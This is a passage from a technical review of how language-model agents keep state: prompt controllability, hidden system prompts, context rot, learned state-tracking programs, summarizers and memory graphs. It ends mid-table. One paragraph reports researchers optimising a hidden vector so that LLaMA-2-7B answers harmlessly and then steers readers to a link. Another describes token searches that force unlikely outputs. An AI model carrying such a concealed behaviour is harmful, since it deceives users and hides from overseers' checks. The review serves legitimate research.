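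This is a weakness of the design. If a bug deletes the line "the white mug is dirty", the model has no second record to check against and will probably carry a dirty mug to the desk. But the text is still a state even if outsiders can edit it. The disagreement is mostly about where to draw the boundary of the system. Perrier and Bennett are right if the system is the model alone. Soatto and colleagues are right if it is the whole loop, including the program that maintains the text, and the loop is what matters for control. Random sampling, which Perrier and Bennett count as a separate problem, doesn't rule out a state either, because the standard equations already allow for disturbances.

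### What prompts can make a model do

Soatto and colleagues asked in May 2023 whether a user can steer a chatbot to any meaningful sentence, by which they mean roughly any sentence that someone could have posted on the internet. Their theorems concern control over the last few tokens in the window. Control requires that, with the newest tokens fixed, some choice of the older ones can produce each possible next token. Their sufficient condition is much stronger. It requires that, with the rest of the window fixed, changing a single token can produce every possible next token, each from exactly one choice. They argue that well-trained chatbots are controllable in the space of meanings, but their experiments test a different part of the theory. The sufficient condition is hard to believe for a long transcript, where replacing one old word will often leave the next token unchanged.

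Later that year, Bhargava and colleagues took measurements on Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which are small or mid-sized by later standards. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a target for the next token, and searched for a prompt of at most 10 tokens that, when placed before the passage, would make the target the model's top choice. The search could use any tokens, whether or not they formed a readable sentence.

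| Target token | Models | Share of targets reached |
|---|---|---|
| The token that came next in the real text | All three | Over 97% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | All three | Over 85% |
| A token drawn evenly from most to least likely | Falcon-7b | 46% |

In some cases, a prompt of at most four tokens made one of the least likely next tokens the most likely one. The paper calls a model k-ε controllable on a data set if prompts of at most k tokens fail for at most a share ε of the targets. When the target is the real next token, k is 10 and ε is about 0.03. The true share of unreachable targets may be smaller, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt would work.

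They also prove that some outputs are unreachable, though only for a single self-attention layer. No prompt of k tokens can produce the wanted output if, at any position, the layer's output for the passage alone has a component orthogonal to the wanted output that is longer than kγ. The factor γ depends on the layer's weights, the passage and the size of the prompt's vectors. Its denominator is a sum with one positive term for each token in the passage, so γ generally shrinks as the passage grows. Ten tokens may therefore have far more influence when placed before a 20-token passage than before a 50,000-token agent history. The 2023 success rates came from passages at the short, easier end of that range.

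Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, moved from single tokens to whole dialogues. They reserve the word "state" for the model's latest reply, but their update rule reads all earlier replies and requests, so the full history still does the work of a state. They measure some property of each reply, such as its length or formality, and divide the possible values into N bins. To find which bins are reachable from one opening, they sample requests, run the dialogue and record where the replies land. With

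m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

samples, the method finds every bin that has at least probability p, with confidence 1 − δ. For 10 bins, with p and δ both at 0.05, that takes 104 runs. The formula contains nothing about the model, so it applies to any model whose outputs someone can measure. To estimate controllability, the method repeats this from many openings and keeps only the bins that it reached from all of them.

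In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked models to write a story with a given formality on a scale from 0 to 1. After each attempt, they told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal. They counted a value as controllable if the model could come within 0.1 of it from at least 90% of the openings. Without examples in the prompt, none of SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole scale within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models also tended to overshoot, even though the feedback included both the requested score and the score of their last attempt.

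A model can cover the whole scale and still miss the value a user asks for. Among Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters, larger models covered more of the scale, but without examples the 14-billion model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for values picked at random. Gemma3-4B, however, was almost perfectly calibrated when asked for strings of a given length. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees hold only for the chosen requests, openings and measure, and they tested only small models.

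The results differ from those of 2023 partly because the inputs differ. Bhargava and colleagues searched for whatever tokens worked best, whereas Cheng and colleagues sampled from requests that a person might plausibly type. An agent's developer is usually closer to Cheng and colleagues' situation, and wants the model to produce a whole action rather than one token.

### What an observer can work out

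In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) study the reverse problem of working out the state from the outputs. They distinguish observability (recovering the initial state) from reconstructibility (recovering the current one). They prove that if the model picks its tokens deterministically, the last t tokens of the state are reconstructible after t steps, and the whole state after C steps.

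The last slot of the shift register contains the token the model has just produced, the slot before it contains the previous one, and so on, so after C steps every slot holds a token the observer has seen. Until then, some slots still contain part of the initial prompt, but an observer who knows that prompt can reconstruct the state at any time. In the mug task, someone with the complete log knows the agent's entire token state.

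The proof relies on the loop feeding back tokens. Liu and colleagues also consider a model that feeds back a continuous vector without converting it into a token. They show that, for some choices of weights and feedback rule, an observer cannot determine either the initial state or the current one from the outputs, even by watching indefinitely.

A hidden system prompt breaks the result for a simpler reason. Liu and colleagues add a slot x₀ that the model reads at every step but that does not shift with the others. Its contents never pass through the output, so waiting C steps doesn't reveal them. Suppose one household agent has a hidden rule never to touch blue objects, and another has no such rule. Both could produce exactly the trace in the mug task, because the white mug was available. An observer could tell them apart only in a house whose sole mug is blue.

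To see how common such cases are, the authors put different contents into the hidden slot of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, gave the models ordinary sentences as user prompts, and compared up to 100 tokens of output. An internal trajectory here is the series of activations from which the model picks its tokens. For each type of content, the table shows the largest group of different internal trajectories found to produce the same text, as a share of all the trajectories.

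| Contents of the hidden slot | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed token | 35% | 20% |
| A fixed vector, the average of ten random tokens | 70% | 15% |
| A vector recomputed at each step from the model's last output | 80% | 30% |

The first row had 100 possible hidden tokens, so about 35 of them led to the same text for GPT-2. In the last row, the observer knew the slot's initial contents but not the setting that controlled how many tokens the vector combined.

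These shares are probably a poor guide to current agents. The models are old, the hidden prompt was a single token, and a random token may have no effect worth detecting. Real system prompts often run to thousands of tokens and strongly affect the output. The shares also depend on the user prompt. When Liu and colleagues optimised it to expose differences among 1,000 hidden tokens in GPT-2, the largest indistinguishable group fell to about 1%.

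A hidden difference is more worrying if it has no effect at first and a harmful one later. Liu and colleagues produced this behaviour in LLaMA-2-7B by optimising a hidden vector. When asked whether language models are dangerous, the model began with the same harmless explanation it gave without the vector, then directed the reader to a link. A user who checked only the first part of the answer would have found nothing wrong. Finding a vector like this took less than 10 minutes on an old consumer graphics card.

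### The size of the state and the cost of reading it

With 128,000 token types, there are 128,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁵¹⁰⁷, possible sequences of 1,000 tokens. Most are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* suggests a smaller estimate, T × b^(K−1), where T is the number of token types, b is the number of tokens that could plausibly come next, and K is the sequence length. If b is 10, an invented and rather low figure, 1,000 tokens still allow about 10¹⁰⁰⁴ plausible states. No planner can list these states and store a value for each. Because long transcripts almost never repeat, an agent can't learn from repeated visits to a state and has to generalise from similar ones.

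An agent that rereads its full history at every step also processes a total number of tokens that grows quadratically with the number of steps. If it adds 500 tokens a step, it reads about 10 million tokens over 200 steps, four times as many as over 100. A KV cache lets the server skip most of this repeated work.

### Whether models still lose accuracy as the history grows

Caching doesn't help if the model uses a long history badly. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the term "context rot" for the fall in performance as the context fills with earlier thoughts, tool calls and observations. Evidence from 2026 suggests that current models still show this effect, though its size depends on the task.

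*General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that selects from a constrained set of outputs. All three lost accuracy on inputs longer than 16,000 tokens. On a collection of tasks called LongBench, Jev fell from 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% on inputs of around 20,000. The longer LongBench tasks may also be harder, so length might not explain the whole drop. The paper's BABILong results are better evidence, because that benchmark places the facts needed for simple questions inside varying amounts of filler text. Accuracy there also declined with length, and all three models did worst when the relevant sentence was near the middle. In a long run, the line about cabinet 1 would end up in the middle if it came after the user's request and before many later observations.

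Answering one question about a long text is easier than acting on it for many steps. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that web agents' success rates can fall from 40–50% on short tasks to below 10% when the same tasks are placed in a longer interaction history, even though the necessary information is still in the context window. These figures come from a 2025 preprint, so newer agents may do better. The review also cites software agents that reread files and repeated failed tool calls as their conversations grew.

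Frontier models have largely saturated RULER, a standard long-context benchmark, but not the newer OOLONG, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). OOLONG's questions require a model to combine information from many parts of a text. Agents have to do this too. An agent can answer "What was in cabinet 1?" from one line of the transcript, but to decide whether the house has no other mug, it must combine the results of every search so far. A strong model might answer the first question reliably at a transcript length where it gets the second one wrong.

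Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that agents' success declines because of the number of steps rather than the length of the context. The study gave nine models tasks such as keeping several account balances up to date as operations were applied. The models received the same operations with either the full history or a shortened history and a carried-over state. Each doubling of the number of operations cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by about 50% with the shortened one. Putting all the operations into a single prompt gave lower success overall, but a similar rate of decline.

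Mittal's results do show that errors accumulate over dependent steps. When the agent had to follow a chain of hidden links with tool calls, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time with four links but only 27% of the time with sixteen. However, the comparison with a shortened history changed the information as well as the length, because shortening also removed some of the model's own earlier work. The tasks had at most 32 short operations, which probably kept the transcripts well below the lengths at which *General Decision Models* reported losses. The models were also older, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

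The two findings are compatible, because an agent can lose accuracy when its history is long and lose more if its program shortens that history carelessly. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* gives an example from a web-research task, in which a summary written at a fixed interval interrupted the agent's reasoning and deleted four facts it had already verified, so the model had to guess.

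## Written summaries and state-update programs

An agent can keep a short text or a set of named fields, such as "holding: white mug", instead of the whole transcript. Both the model and a person can read all of it at every step. The agent's success then depends heavily on the state-update function.

### Three ways to update a written state

An agent can keep its state in a summary that the model rewrites. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) makes two model calls per step. In the first, the model receives the old summary, the last action and its result, and is told to write a new summary that includes all important new information. In the second, it receives only the task instructions and the new summary, and chooses an action. Other systems rewrite the summary only when the context passes a length limit, so the latest steps keep their original wording until then.

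The state can also be a form, with fields that a designer chooses and the model fills in. In StateAct, a method described by Chittepu and colleagues, the model writes its goal and current state at every step. The system in *Behavioral Continuity in Agentic LLMs* keeps goals and constraints in named fields that people can audit, and fixed rules govern how those fields change. When a user directly attacked the agent's assigned role, all five models tested kept to the role with these fields and abandoned it without them. However, the benchmark had only five cases and came from the same paper.

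Storing the state as a form doesn't always save tokens. The agent in *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a state with four parts: the user's query and working context, past actions and reasoning, observations, and a record of steps and budget. It used about 1,294 tokens per question, compared with 547 for a standard agent loop, and its answers scored slightly lower. The agent also has the model rate its possible next moves, which probably accounts for some of the extra tokens.

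The last option is a parser, an ordinary program that looks for known phrases in each observation and changes the fields accordingly. It needs no model call, and the same observation always has the same effect on the same state.

In the mug task, the three rules might produce these states after step 3:

| Update rule | State |
|---|---|
| Model rewrites a summary | "Cabinet 1 had no mug. There is a dirty white mug on the shelf, which needs washing. The blue mug in the sink is a backup." |
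| Model fills in a form | Condition: use the blue one only if there is no other. Holding: nothing. Searched: cabinet 1, sink, shelf. Mugs: blue (sink), white (shelf, dirty) |
| Program parses observations | location = shelf; held = none; searched = [cabinet 1, sink, shelf]; blue mug = sink; white mug = shelf, dirty |

All three lead to the right next action. But suppose the white mug breaks while the agent is washing it. "Use the blue one only if there is no other" now requires the agent to search the rest of the house for another mug, whereas the paraphrase "the blue mug is a backup" sends it straight back to the sink. The form avoids this paraphrase only because its designer expected users to set conditions. The program's state omits the condition, which is harmless as long as the user's request stays in the prompt.

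Even when the user's words are kept, the state can lose the facts needed to apply them. One of the programs produced by Chittepu and colleagues' search handles simple pick-and-place tasks. When a matching object appears and the agent's hands are empty, it records the object's location, changes the phase to "pickup" and clears its list of places still to search. In the mug task, it would probably do this on seeing the blue mug at step 2, if the observations used the phrasing it expects. The model could still read the condition in its prompt, but the state would no longer list the other places to look.

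### A genetic search for update programs

Chittepu and colleagues write their state-update function φ as a Python program that starts from an empty state. Their objective sets λ, the penalty per token, to 0.0005. Among programs that keep at least 90% of the full-history success rate, saving 100 tokens a step therefore counts as much as gaining five percentage points of success.

The method starts with one simple program that accumulates the history, then builds a population of up to eight programs. In each round, it draws three programs at random and takes the best as a parent. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then either changes one parent or combines two. It uses recorded runs of the agent, both with the parent programs and with the full history, and a diagnosis of what information the state lacked.

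The agent then tries the new program on the training tasks. If the success rate drops too much, or the program uses at least as many tokens as the starting program, the model diagnoses the failure and rewrites the program, up to three times. Only the best version joins the population. After ten rounds in one environment, or five in the other, the method returns the best program it has found.

The first program generated met both limits in only 2 of 10 task families. Across the ten searches, a better program replaced the previous best 26 times, and 16 of those improvements came only after repair, so a single request to "write a good state tracker" would usually have given a worse result.

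The 10% tolerance is rather coarse. Six of the families had 12 training tasks, and the agent attempted each task once per program. If the agent solves 9 of 12 with the full history, 90% of that is 8.1, so the program must also solve at least 9. A program with a true success rate of 70% would pass about half the time by luck.

### Results by task family

ALFWorld is a simulated house that the agent explores through text, and its Clean & Place tasks closely resemble the mug task. In ScienceWorld, the agent carries out simple experiments, also through text. Chittepu and colleagues ran a separate search for each kind of task and used GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent throughout. They also tested the agent with only its most recent steps, keeping about as much text as the learned state contained. The success rates below are averages over three runs, and the token counts come from the main evaluation.

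| Task family (test tasks) | Success, full history | Success, learned state | Success, recent steps of equal length | Input tokens per step, full → learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALFWorld** | | | | |
| Pick & Place (47) | 99% | 96% | 70% | 281 → 82 (−71%) |
| Look in Light (19) | 98% | 100% | 95% | 296 → 247 (−17%) |
| Clean & Place (46) | 70% | 73% | 70% | 519 → 245 (−53%) |
| Heat & Place (27) | 78% | 85% | 60% | 555 → 172 (−69%) |
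| Cool & Place (34) | 75% | 73% | 61% | 561 → 167 (−70%) |
| Two Objects (29) | 92% | 89% | 91% | 430 → 402 (−7%) |
| **ScienceWorld** | | | | |
| Lifespan (12) | 86% | 92% | 89% | 260 → 136 (−48%) |
| Forces (12) | 64% | 69% | 69% | 394 → 412 (+5%) |
| Classification (16) | 44% | 46% | 42% | 395 → 169 (−57%) |
| Genetics (12) | 69% | 86% | 86% | 401 → 247 (−38%) |

Over all 254 tasks, the agent succeeded 81.9% of the time with the learned state and 80.2% with the full history. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to +5.3 points, so using the learned state is unlikely to lower the average success rate by much more than two points.

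The savings vary widely. For Two Objects and Forces, the search ended with programs of 10 and 18 lines that just keep the last 40 steps. Forces tasks stop after 40 steps, so the learned state and the full history contained the same interactions. The full-history agent scored 42%, 92% and 58% in its three runs, so one run on 12 tasks establishes little.

The learned state beat recent history of equal length by 10 points on average. This is good evidence that the programs do more than shorten the text, but nearly all of the advantage comes from three families: Pick & Place, Heat & Place and Cool & Place. In the other seven, the scores differed by about five points or less. A short window of recent steps is therefore worth trying before running a search.

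To find out which fields mattered, Chittepu and colleagues let the program maintain the full state but hid one group of fields at a time from the model. Hiding the fields that track progress cut success by 36 points, and hiding the record of places already searched cut it by 29. Hiding the goal made no measurable difference, because it was already in the prompt. In Clean & Place, hiding the flags for which objects were clean reduced success from 73% to 4%. The agent found and washed the object, then kept washing it until it ran out of steps. Chittepu and colleagues note that a field can be essential even if the model never mentions it in its reasoning, so counting mentions is a poor way to decide what to delete.

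The largest reduction in input tokens, an average of 95% across calls, was in BabyAI, a grid of rooms in which the agent has up to 576 steps to reach an object. The full history grew to 27,500 tokens per call at the step limit, while the learned state stayed at about 250. The program calculates the agent's position from the agent's moves and stores the target's last observed location. The success rates on 50 test tasks didn't differ significantly, but a test with so few tasks could miss a moderate difference.

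### How far these results extend

In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, full histories averaged only about 260 to 560 tokens per step, so the 71% cut in Pick & Place removed just 199 tokens per step. Models can easily read 500 tokens, so these experiments don't show whether a learned state helps an agent whose history is too long to use well. BabyAI is better evidence about history length, though it is one task in a simple world.

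The environments also suit parsers unusually well. The learned programs look for phrases such as "you arrive at" and "you see", which the simulator always uses in the same way. No short list of patterns covers the error messages, documentation and user remarks that a coding agent reads. The programs already run to 428 lines for the task of heating an object and putting it somewhere.

Each family needed its own search. Together, the ten searches used 17.7 million tokens to write and diagnose programs, plus 5,948 trial runs. For Clean & Place, writing and diagnosis took 3.8 million tokens, and the resulting program saves 274 tokens a step. Assuming 20 steps per task, the agent must complete about 700 tasks to recover those tokens, not counting the trial runs. BabyAI's search used 8.6 million tokens, but its program saves about 1.8 million per task, so five tasks are enough. The approach makes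 most sense for long tasks that an agent repeats many times.

The programs transferred fairly well to another model. With Qwen-3.5-397B and no new search, average success on ALFWorld was 1.5 points below that model's success with the full history, a difference that could be due to chance. But success on Look in Light tasks fell from 95% to 84%. Both models are also strong, so these results are little evidence of how well the programs would work with weaker ones.

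### Summarizers that learn from failure or reward

A model can summarize text that no parser was written to handle, and researchers have found several ways to improve these summaries. *ACON* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) revises the model's written instructions for summarizing without changing its weights. The method runs an agent on training tasks with and without compression and selects the tasks where only the compressed run fails. A model then compares the two contexts, identifies what the summary lost and revises the instructions. An optional second round uses successful runs to identify which information the agent actually used, so that summaries can be shorter.

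On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps through code, ACON solved 56.5% of tasks using GPT-4.1 and a history limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with 56.0% for the full history and 43.5% for a generic summarizing instruction. Compared with the full history, success rose on easy and medium tasks but fell from 39.7% to 30.2% on hard ones, which are the longest and need compression most. The estimated cost per task fell from $0.33 to $0.29, but this leaves out the discount for cached input, which would probably favour the full history. In a separate test on local hardware, tasks took about 20% longer because of the extra model calls.

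Later comparisons have been less favourable to ACON. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) used its AppWorld instructions with MiniMax-M3, a newer model. The model solved about 62% of tasks with ACON, 71% with the ordinary compaction prompt of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and 86% with the full history. Chittepu and colleagues rebuilt ACON for their own environments, where it solved 25% of Heat & Place tasks and a fixed summarizing prompt solved 63%, although ACON did better on Cool & Place. Both papers propose competing methods, so their results should be read with some caution, but ACON's advantage seems to depend on the model and the task.

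Some systems use reinforcement learning to train the model itself to maintain the state. *MemAgent* (2025) does this without major changes to the model's architecture. In *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model learns to write an "internal state" that combines memory and reasoning, and the system deletes older material after each turn. The model is rewarded only for completing the task, so it has to learn what to keep.

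Zhou and colleagues trained MEM1 on pairs of questions that required searching, then tested it on up to 16 at once. As the number of questions rose from 2 to 16, its peak context grew only from 640 to 1,040 tokens. With 16 questions, it answered only about 2 exactly right, which was 3.5 times as many as the 0.6 from a model twice its size without this training. The method also needs tasks whose success a program can check.

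A reward given only at the end of a task gives little guidance about which of twenty summaries went wrong. Lidayan and colleagues therefore separate the summary from the reasoning and grade each summary during training. In a code-breaking game, they compute from the full history which symbols are still possible at each position, and reward a summary only if it lists exactly those symbols. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this grading needed slightly fewer guesses than a model trained with the full history, but it needed more when trained without the grading.

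Few real tasks allow such an exact check. For a programming task in which the model questions a simulated user, each new summary was instead graded by how well the model could reconstruct the latest observation from it, given the old summary and the last action. The resulting code passed 48% of tests, compared with 46% without grading and 52% with the full history.

### Why errors compound

If each rewrite has a 98% chance of preserving a given fact, independently of the others, the fact has only a 36% chance of surviving 50 rewrites. Rewriting the summary every ten steps instead of every step cuts this to five rewrites and raises the chance to 90%. Real errors are not independent, but the example shows why a summarizer that looks nearly perfect in a single test can fail in a long run. A model that misreads its full history at step 10 can still read it correctly at step 11, but a model that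 keeps only a summary can't go back to the original after a bad rewrite.

Lidayan and colleagues saw this happen with three older models: DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For models without special training, replacing the history with a summary lowered success by as much as 58% in some games. In one type of error, a model drew a false conclusion, such as that a secret code could not repeat a character, and carried it forward. In another, the summary included events that had never happened. A contradictory observation sometimes led the model to correct itself, but often too late to win.

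Min and colleagues show that newer models still have difficulties, and that losing facts may not be the only problem. They measured how far the actions an agent would choose with the full history differed from those it would choose with each of three shorter contexts.

| Context | Distance from full-history choices |
|---|---|
| Old summary plus the new steps in their original wording | 0.149 |
| New summary that includes those steps | 0.233 |
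| Old summary without the new steps | 0.289 |

Summarizing the new steps recovered only about 40% of the influence they had in their original wording. Min and colleagues also restarted agents from the same point with the context from either just before or just after a summary. The first action after a summary was about 11 percentage points more likely to fail, and agents more often repeated calls they had already made. At the tightest limit, agents with a summary were less likely to stop when the task was finished. The experiments don't show whether the model lacked information or had it but used it badly.

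Deleting the oldest steps sometimes works as well as summarizing. In an initial test on 147 AppWorld tasks, deletion matched or slightly beat summarizing at limits of 4,000 tokens and above. It did much worse only at the tightest limit, where it succeeded on 42% of tasks and summarizing on 73%. On a second set of tasks with a 4,096-token limit, OpenClaw's summaries did better than deletion with MiniMax-M3 (71% to 64%) but worse with Kimi-K2.7-Code (46% to 58%). Deletion does relatively little harm in AppWorld because an agent can usually ask an app for the same information again.

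Min and colleagues used the restarts to improve the summarizing prompt. They generated several summaries at the same point, preferred those that led to the fewest failed or repeated actions, and had a model revise the prompt to produce summaries like them. MiniMax-M3's success rate rose from 71% to 77%, still nine points below its rate with the full history. The same prompt brought Kimi-K2.7-Code to 84.5%, slightly above the 82.7% it reached with no compression. Careless instructions therefore seem to cause much of the loss, and better ones can recover a good part of it. But the method counts only visible failures, so it can miss an incorrect summary that causes no immediate error.

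### What a written state discards

Exact wording is often the first thing a summary loses. This rarely matters for "the mug is dirty", but it does for a file path, an error message or a variable name. In Min and colleagues' preliminary experiments, a wrong variable name in a summary made the agent's code fail. The model revising the prompt responded to the failure by adding an incorrect rule that variables don't survive between sessions, which contradicted the agent's instructions. A form can preserve such details by copying them unchanged, if its designer knows which ones to copy.

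A summary also tends to lose provenance, meaning where a claim came from and when. The agent may have observed that "the white mug is clean", inferred it from having tried to wash the mug, or made it up while rewriting an earlier summary, and the summary doesn't show which. If a later observation contradicts the claim, the agent can't judge which to trust. Recording the step number beside each fact would help and take only a few more tokens, but only if the agent can still check the transcript.

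Facts that become useful only later are the hardest to keep, because nothing marks them as important when they arrive. *AgentOCR* avoids choosing what to keep by turning the whole history into an image, which a vision model can read using less than half as many tokens as the text. It preserved over 95% of the text agent's performance, but the image still grows with the history. A summary with a size limit has to leave some facts out. For the Cool & Place task, Chittepu and colleagues' search found a program that deletes its list of searched places as soon as the agent has the object it was looking for. This saves tokens in almost every run, but if the object turns out to be the wrong one, the agent has to search the house again.

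An agent can sometimes recover a lost fact by looking it up again, but this takes extra steps. In Kang and colleagues' AppWorld test, the average number of steps rose from 16 with the full history to 23 with ACON. Looking again doesn't help if the source was a remark the user made once or a web page that has since changed.

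## Memory graphs

A written summary has to fit in the prompt, so the model must leave something out each time it rewrites the summary. A memory graph is stored in a database outside the context window, so it can hold a record of every object, person and event the agent has come across. The agent reads only the part that seems relevant to the current step.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-based Agent Memory*, list writing, reading, updating and deleting a record as the four basic operations on such a store. They also treat simpler memories as special cases of graphs. A transcript is a chain of nodes, and a store of embedding vectors is a graph in which every two records share an edge weighted by their similarity. Almost any memory is a graph by that definition. The practical question is whether breaking text up into entities and relations helps, and the evidence is mixed.

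### One cycle of a memory graph

The graph at step t has three parts:

G(t) = (V(t), E(t), A(t))

V(t) is the set of nodes, which usually stand for entities such as the white mug. E(t) is the set of edges, each a triple of source, relation and target, such as (white mug, on, shelf). A(t) contains the attributes of nodes and edges, such as types, embeddings and timestamps. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) give nearly the same definition for Mem0g, the graph version of their company's memory system. The basic version, Mem0, stores short facts as separate records.

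Suppose the household agent reads "There is a dirty white mug on the shelf." In Mem0g, a model first extracts the entities and their types, here an object and a location. It then proposes relations between them, which gives (white mug, on, shelf) and (white mug, has condition, dirty).

The system next compares the embeddings of the new entities with those of existing nodes, and reuses a node if the similarity is above a threshold. *Selective Forgetting* (Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi, 2026) first looks for a node with an identical title, and otherwise merges two nodes if their cosine similarity is above 0.92, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. If the threshold is too low, the system may merge the white mug with the blue one. If it is too high, "the white mug" and "the mug from the shelf" may become two nodes, one marked clean and the other dirty.

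After step 5, the new edge (white mug, has condition, clean) conflicts with an old one. Mem0g uses a model to identify obsolete edges. It keeps them in the graph, marked as invalid, so that the agent can still answer questions about the past. *post-graph-rag* (Rajah, 2026) describes an open-source graph memory that usually does this without a model. The developer declares groups of relations that cannot hold together, and a later relation from the same group replaces an earlier one between the same two entities. This rule misses a change of target, such as when a person moves from Paris to Berlin, because the relation ("lives in") stays the same. The system has an optional model check for such cases.

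A newer statement should only sometimes replace an older one. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between changes in the world, corrections of mistakes, and statements that hold in different contexts, such as a user wanting coffee at work and tea at home.

The system then stores the graph, in Mem0g's case in the graph database Neo4j. When the agent needs information, Mem0g picks out the entities in the query, finds their nodes and follows the edges in both directions. It also compares an embedding of the whole query with every triple. The system writes the results into the prompt as text, and the model chooses its action.

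### When a fact held and when the system learned it

An edge can record two kinds of time. Valid time is the period in which the fact held in the world, and transaction time is the period in which the database listed it as true. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (Niksarli and Baheti, 2026) describes a store that never overwrites a record. Each memory has one permanent node linked to a series of versions, and every version has a start and an end for both kinds of time.

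Suppose the agent sees the blue mug in the sink at 14:02. A housemate takes it at 14:05 but mentions this only at 14:20. The store then contains two versions of the same fact:

| Fact | Valid time | Transaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Blue mug in the sink | 14:02 to no known end | 14:02 to 14:20 |
| Blue mug in the sink | 14:02 to 14:05 | 14:20 to no known end |

A query for the mug's location at 14:10, run against the database as it stood at 14:15, returns the first version of the fact, which puts the mug in the sink. The same query against the database as it stood at 14:30 shows that this fact no longer held at 14:10. The second answer is correct, but the first explains why the agent walked to an empty sink at 14:10. A graph that stored only valid time would lose that explanation once the system corrected the record.

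Most conversation doesn't give dates this clearly. Rajah's system fills in a valid time only if the text states one, and treats an undated relation as always valid unless a later relation replaces it. It relies mainly on document order to decide what is current.

### The mug task as triples

Much of the mug trace fits the format well:

| Triple | First seen | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| (blue mug, in, sink) | Step 2 | |
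| (white mug, on, shelf) | Step 3 | Step 4 |
| (white mug, has condition, dirty) | Step 3 | Step 5 |
| (agent, holds, white mug) | Step 4 | |
| (white mug, has condition, clean) | Step 5 | |

"Cabinet 1 is empty" is harder to represent because it names only one entity. Rajah's system can mark a relation as denied, so it could record that the white mug is not in cabinet 1, but only for mugs that already have a node. Without some record of the search, a cabinet with no mug also looks the same in the graph as one nobody has opened. A designer can add an attribute such as "searched at step 1, found empty", the same kind of field that update programs keep.

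The user's request is harder to represent in a graph. "A clean mug" refers to any mug that qualifies, so there is no node to attach it to. "Use the blue one only if there is no other" makes an action depend on a claim about every mug in the house. A triple such as (user, dislikes, blue mug) drops this condition and would leave the agent without a mug to use if the only one is blue. The practical solution is to keep the request as text, either in the prompt or on a node.

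Some events also involve more than two things. Washing a mug, for example, connects the agent, the mug and the sink. Nguyen and colleagues describe memories that represent such events with hyperedges, which can join any number of nodes. An ordinary graph can instead represent each event as its own node.

### The model acts on an excerpt

The full cycle has three parts, and the model takes part in the last one as the decision-maker:

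G(t) = φ(G(t−1), o(t), a(t−1))

c(t) = r(G(t), q(t))

P(next action is a) = π(a | c(t), recent text)

The update function φ writes the latest observation and action into the graph. The retrieval function r takes the graph and a query q(t) and returns an excerpt c(t), usually a few triples or passages. The policy π is the language model, which receives only the excerpt, the instructions and any recent text in the prompt.

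Two graphs that produce the same excerpt give the model the same input if the rest of the prompt is unchanged. The agent therefore has only a partial view of its own memory, as it does of the house. Even a perfect graph doesn't help if retrieval returns the wrong edges. A fact can be lost when φ writes the graph or when r reads it, and the two faults need different fixes.

Reading from the graph can also change it. In Rusu and colleagues' system, each retrieval raises the access count of the nodes it visits, and those counts later affect which nodes the system deletes, so two runs with the same observations but different queries can end up with different memories.

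### Losses on writing

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking How to Remember*, measured how much of the wording of reference answers appeared in a memory. Extracted facts contained 14.5% less of that wording than the original dialogue. In one example, the extraction left out the word "trans", so the stored facts didn't include a complete answer to a question that depended on it. They stored facts as separate records rather than graph edges, but Mem0g also relies on a model to reduce conversation to short statements.

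Extraction can be inconsistent too. Sun and colleagues give the example of the Pomodoro technique, which some speakers name and others describe as 25 minutes on and 5 minutes off. Extraction with a fixed prompt doesn't match the name to the description. Rajah found a related fault in extraction from financial reports, where the model created entities such as "Boeing Commercial Airplanes revenue increase". No other document will use that phrase, so the node stays isolated and searches rarely benefit from it.

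Sometimes a designer causes the loss by deciding what to index. Niksarli and Baheti stored only the user's messages because they assumed the assistant could regenerate its own. They tested the store on LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories, using ten questions of each type. The top ten search results contained the answer for nine of the ten questions about what the user had said, but for only two of the ten about what the assistant had said. Changing the search could not have fixed this, because the missing answers weren't in the database.

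A memory graph can lose what the assistant said even when it is built from both speakers' messages. Rusu and colleagues built such a graph by extracting entities and relations as triples, and compared it with a flat store that kept each message unchanged. On the 56 questions about the assistant's earlier replies, a judge model marked 61% of the graph's answers correct, compared with 91% of the flat store's. The triples may keep the topic of a recommendation but omit the recommendation itself.

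The obvious fix is to keep the source text and link each fact to it. Sun and colleagues' TriMem searches the extracted facts, then follows a link from each result to the conversation it came from. Searching the facts was more accurate than searching raw dialogue, and the retrieved material averaged only about 1,200 tokens. *SodaMem* (Wan, Wu and Lyu, 2026) also rejects any extracted fact unless it cites words that occur in the source.

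These links restore lost detail, but only around facts that the model extracted. If the model extracted nothing from a passage, no link leads to that passage, though a direct search of the original text could still find it.

### Losses on reading

Rajah's most useful experiment tested four answering models on 499 LongMemEval questions. For each question, the models received relations from the same graph, and the only difference was whether the relations included the dates on which they had held.

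| Question type | Without dates | With dates |
|---|---|---|
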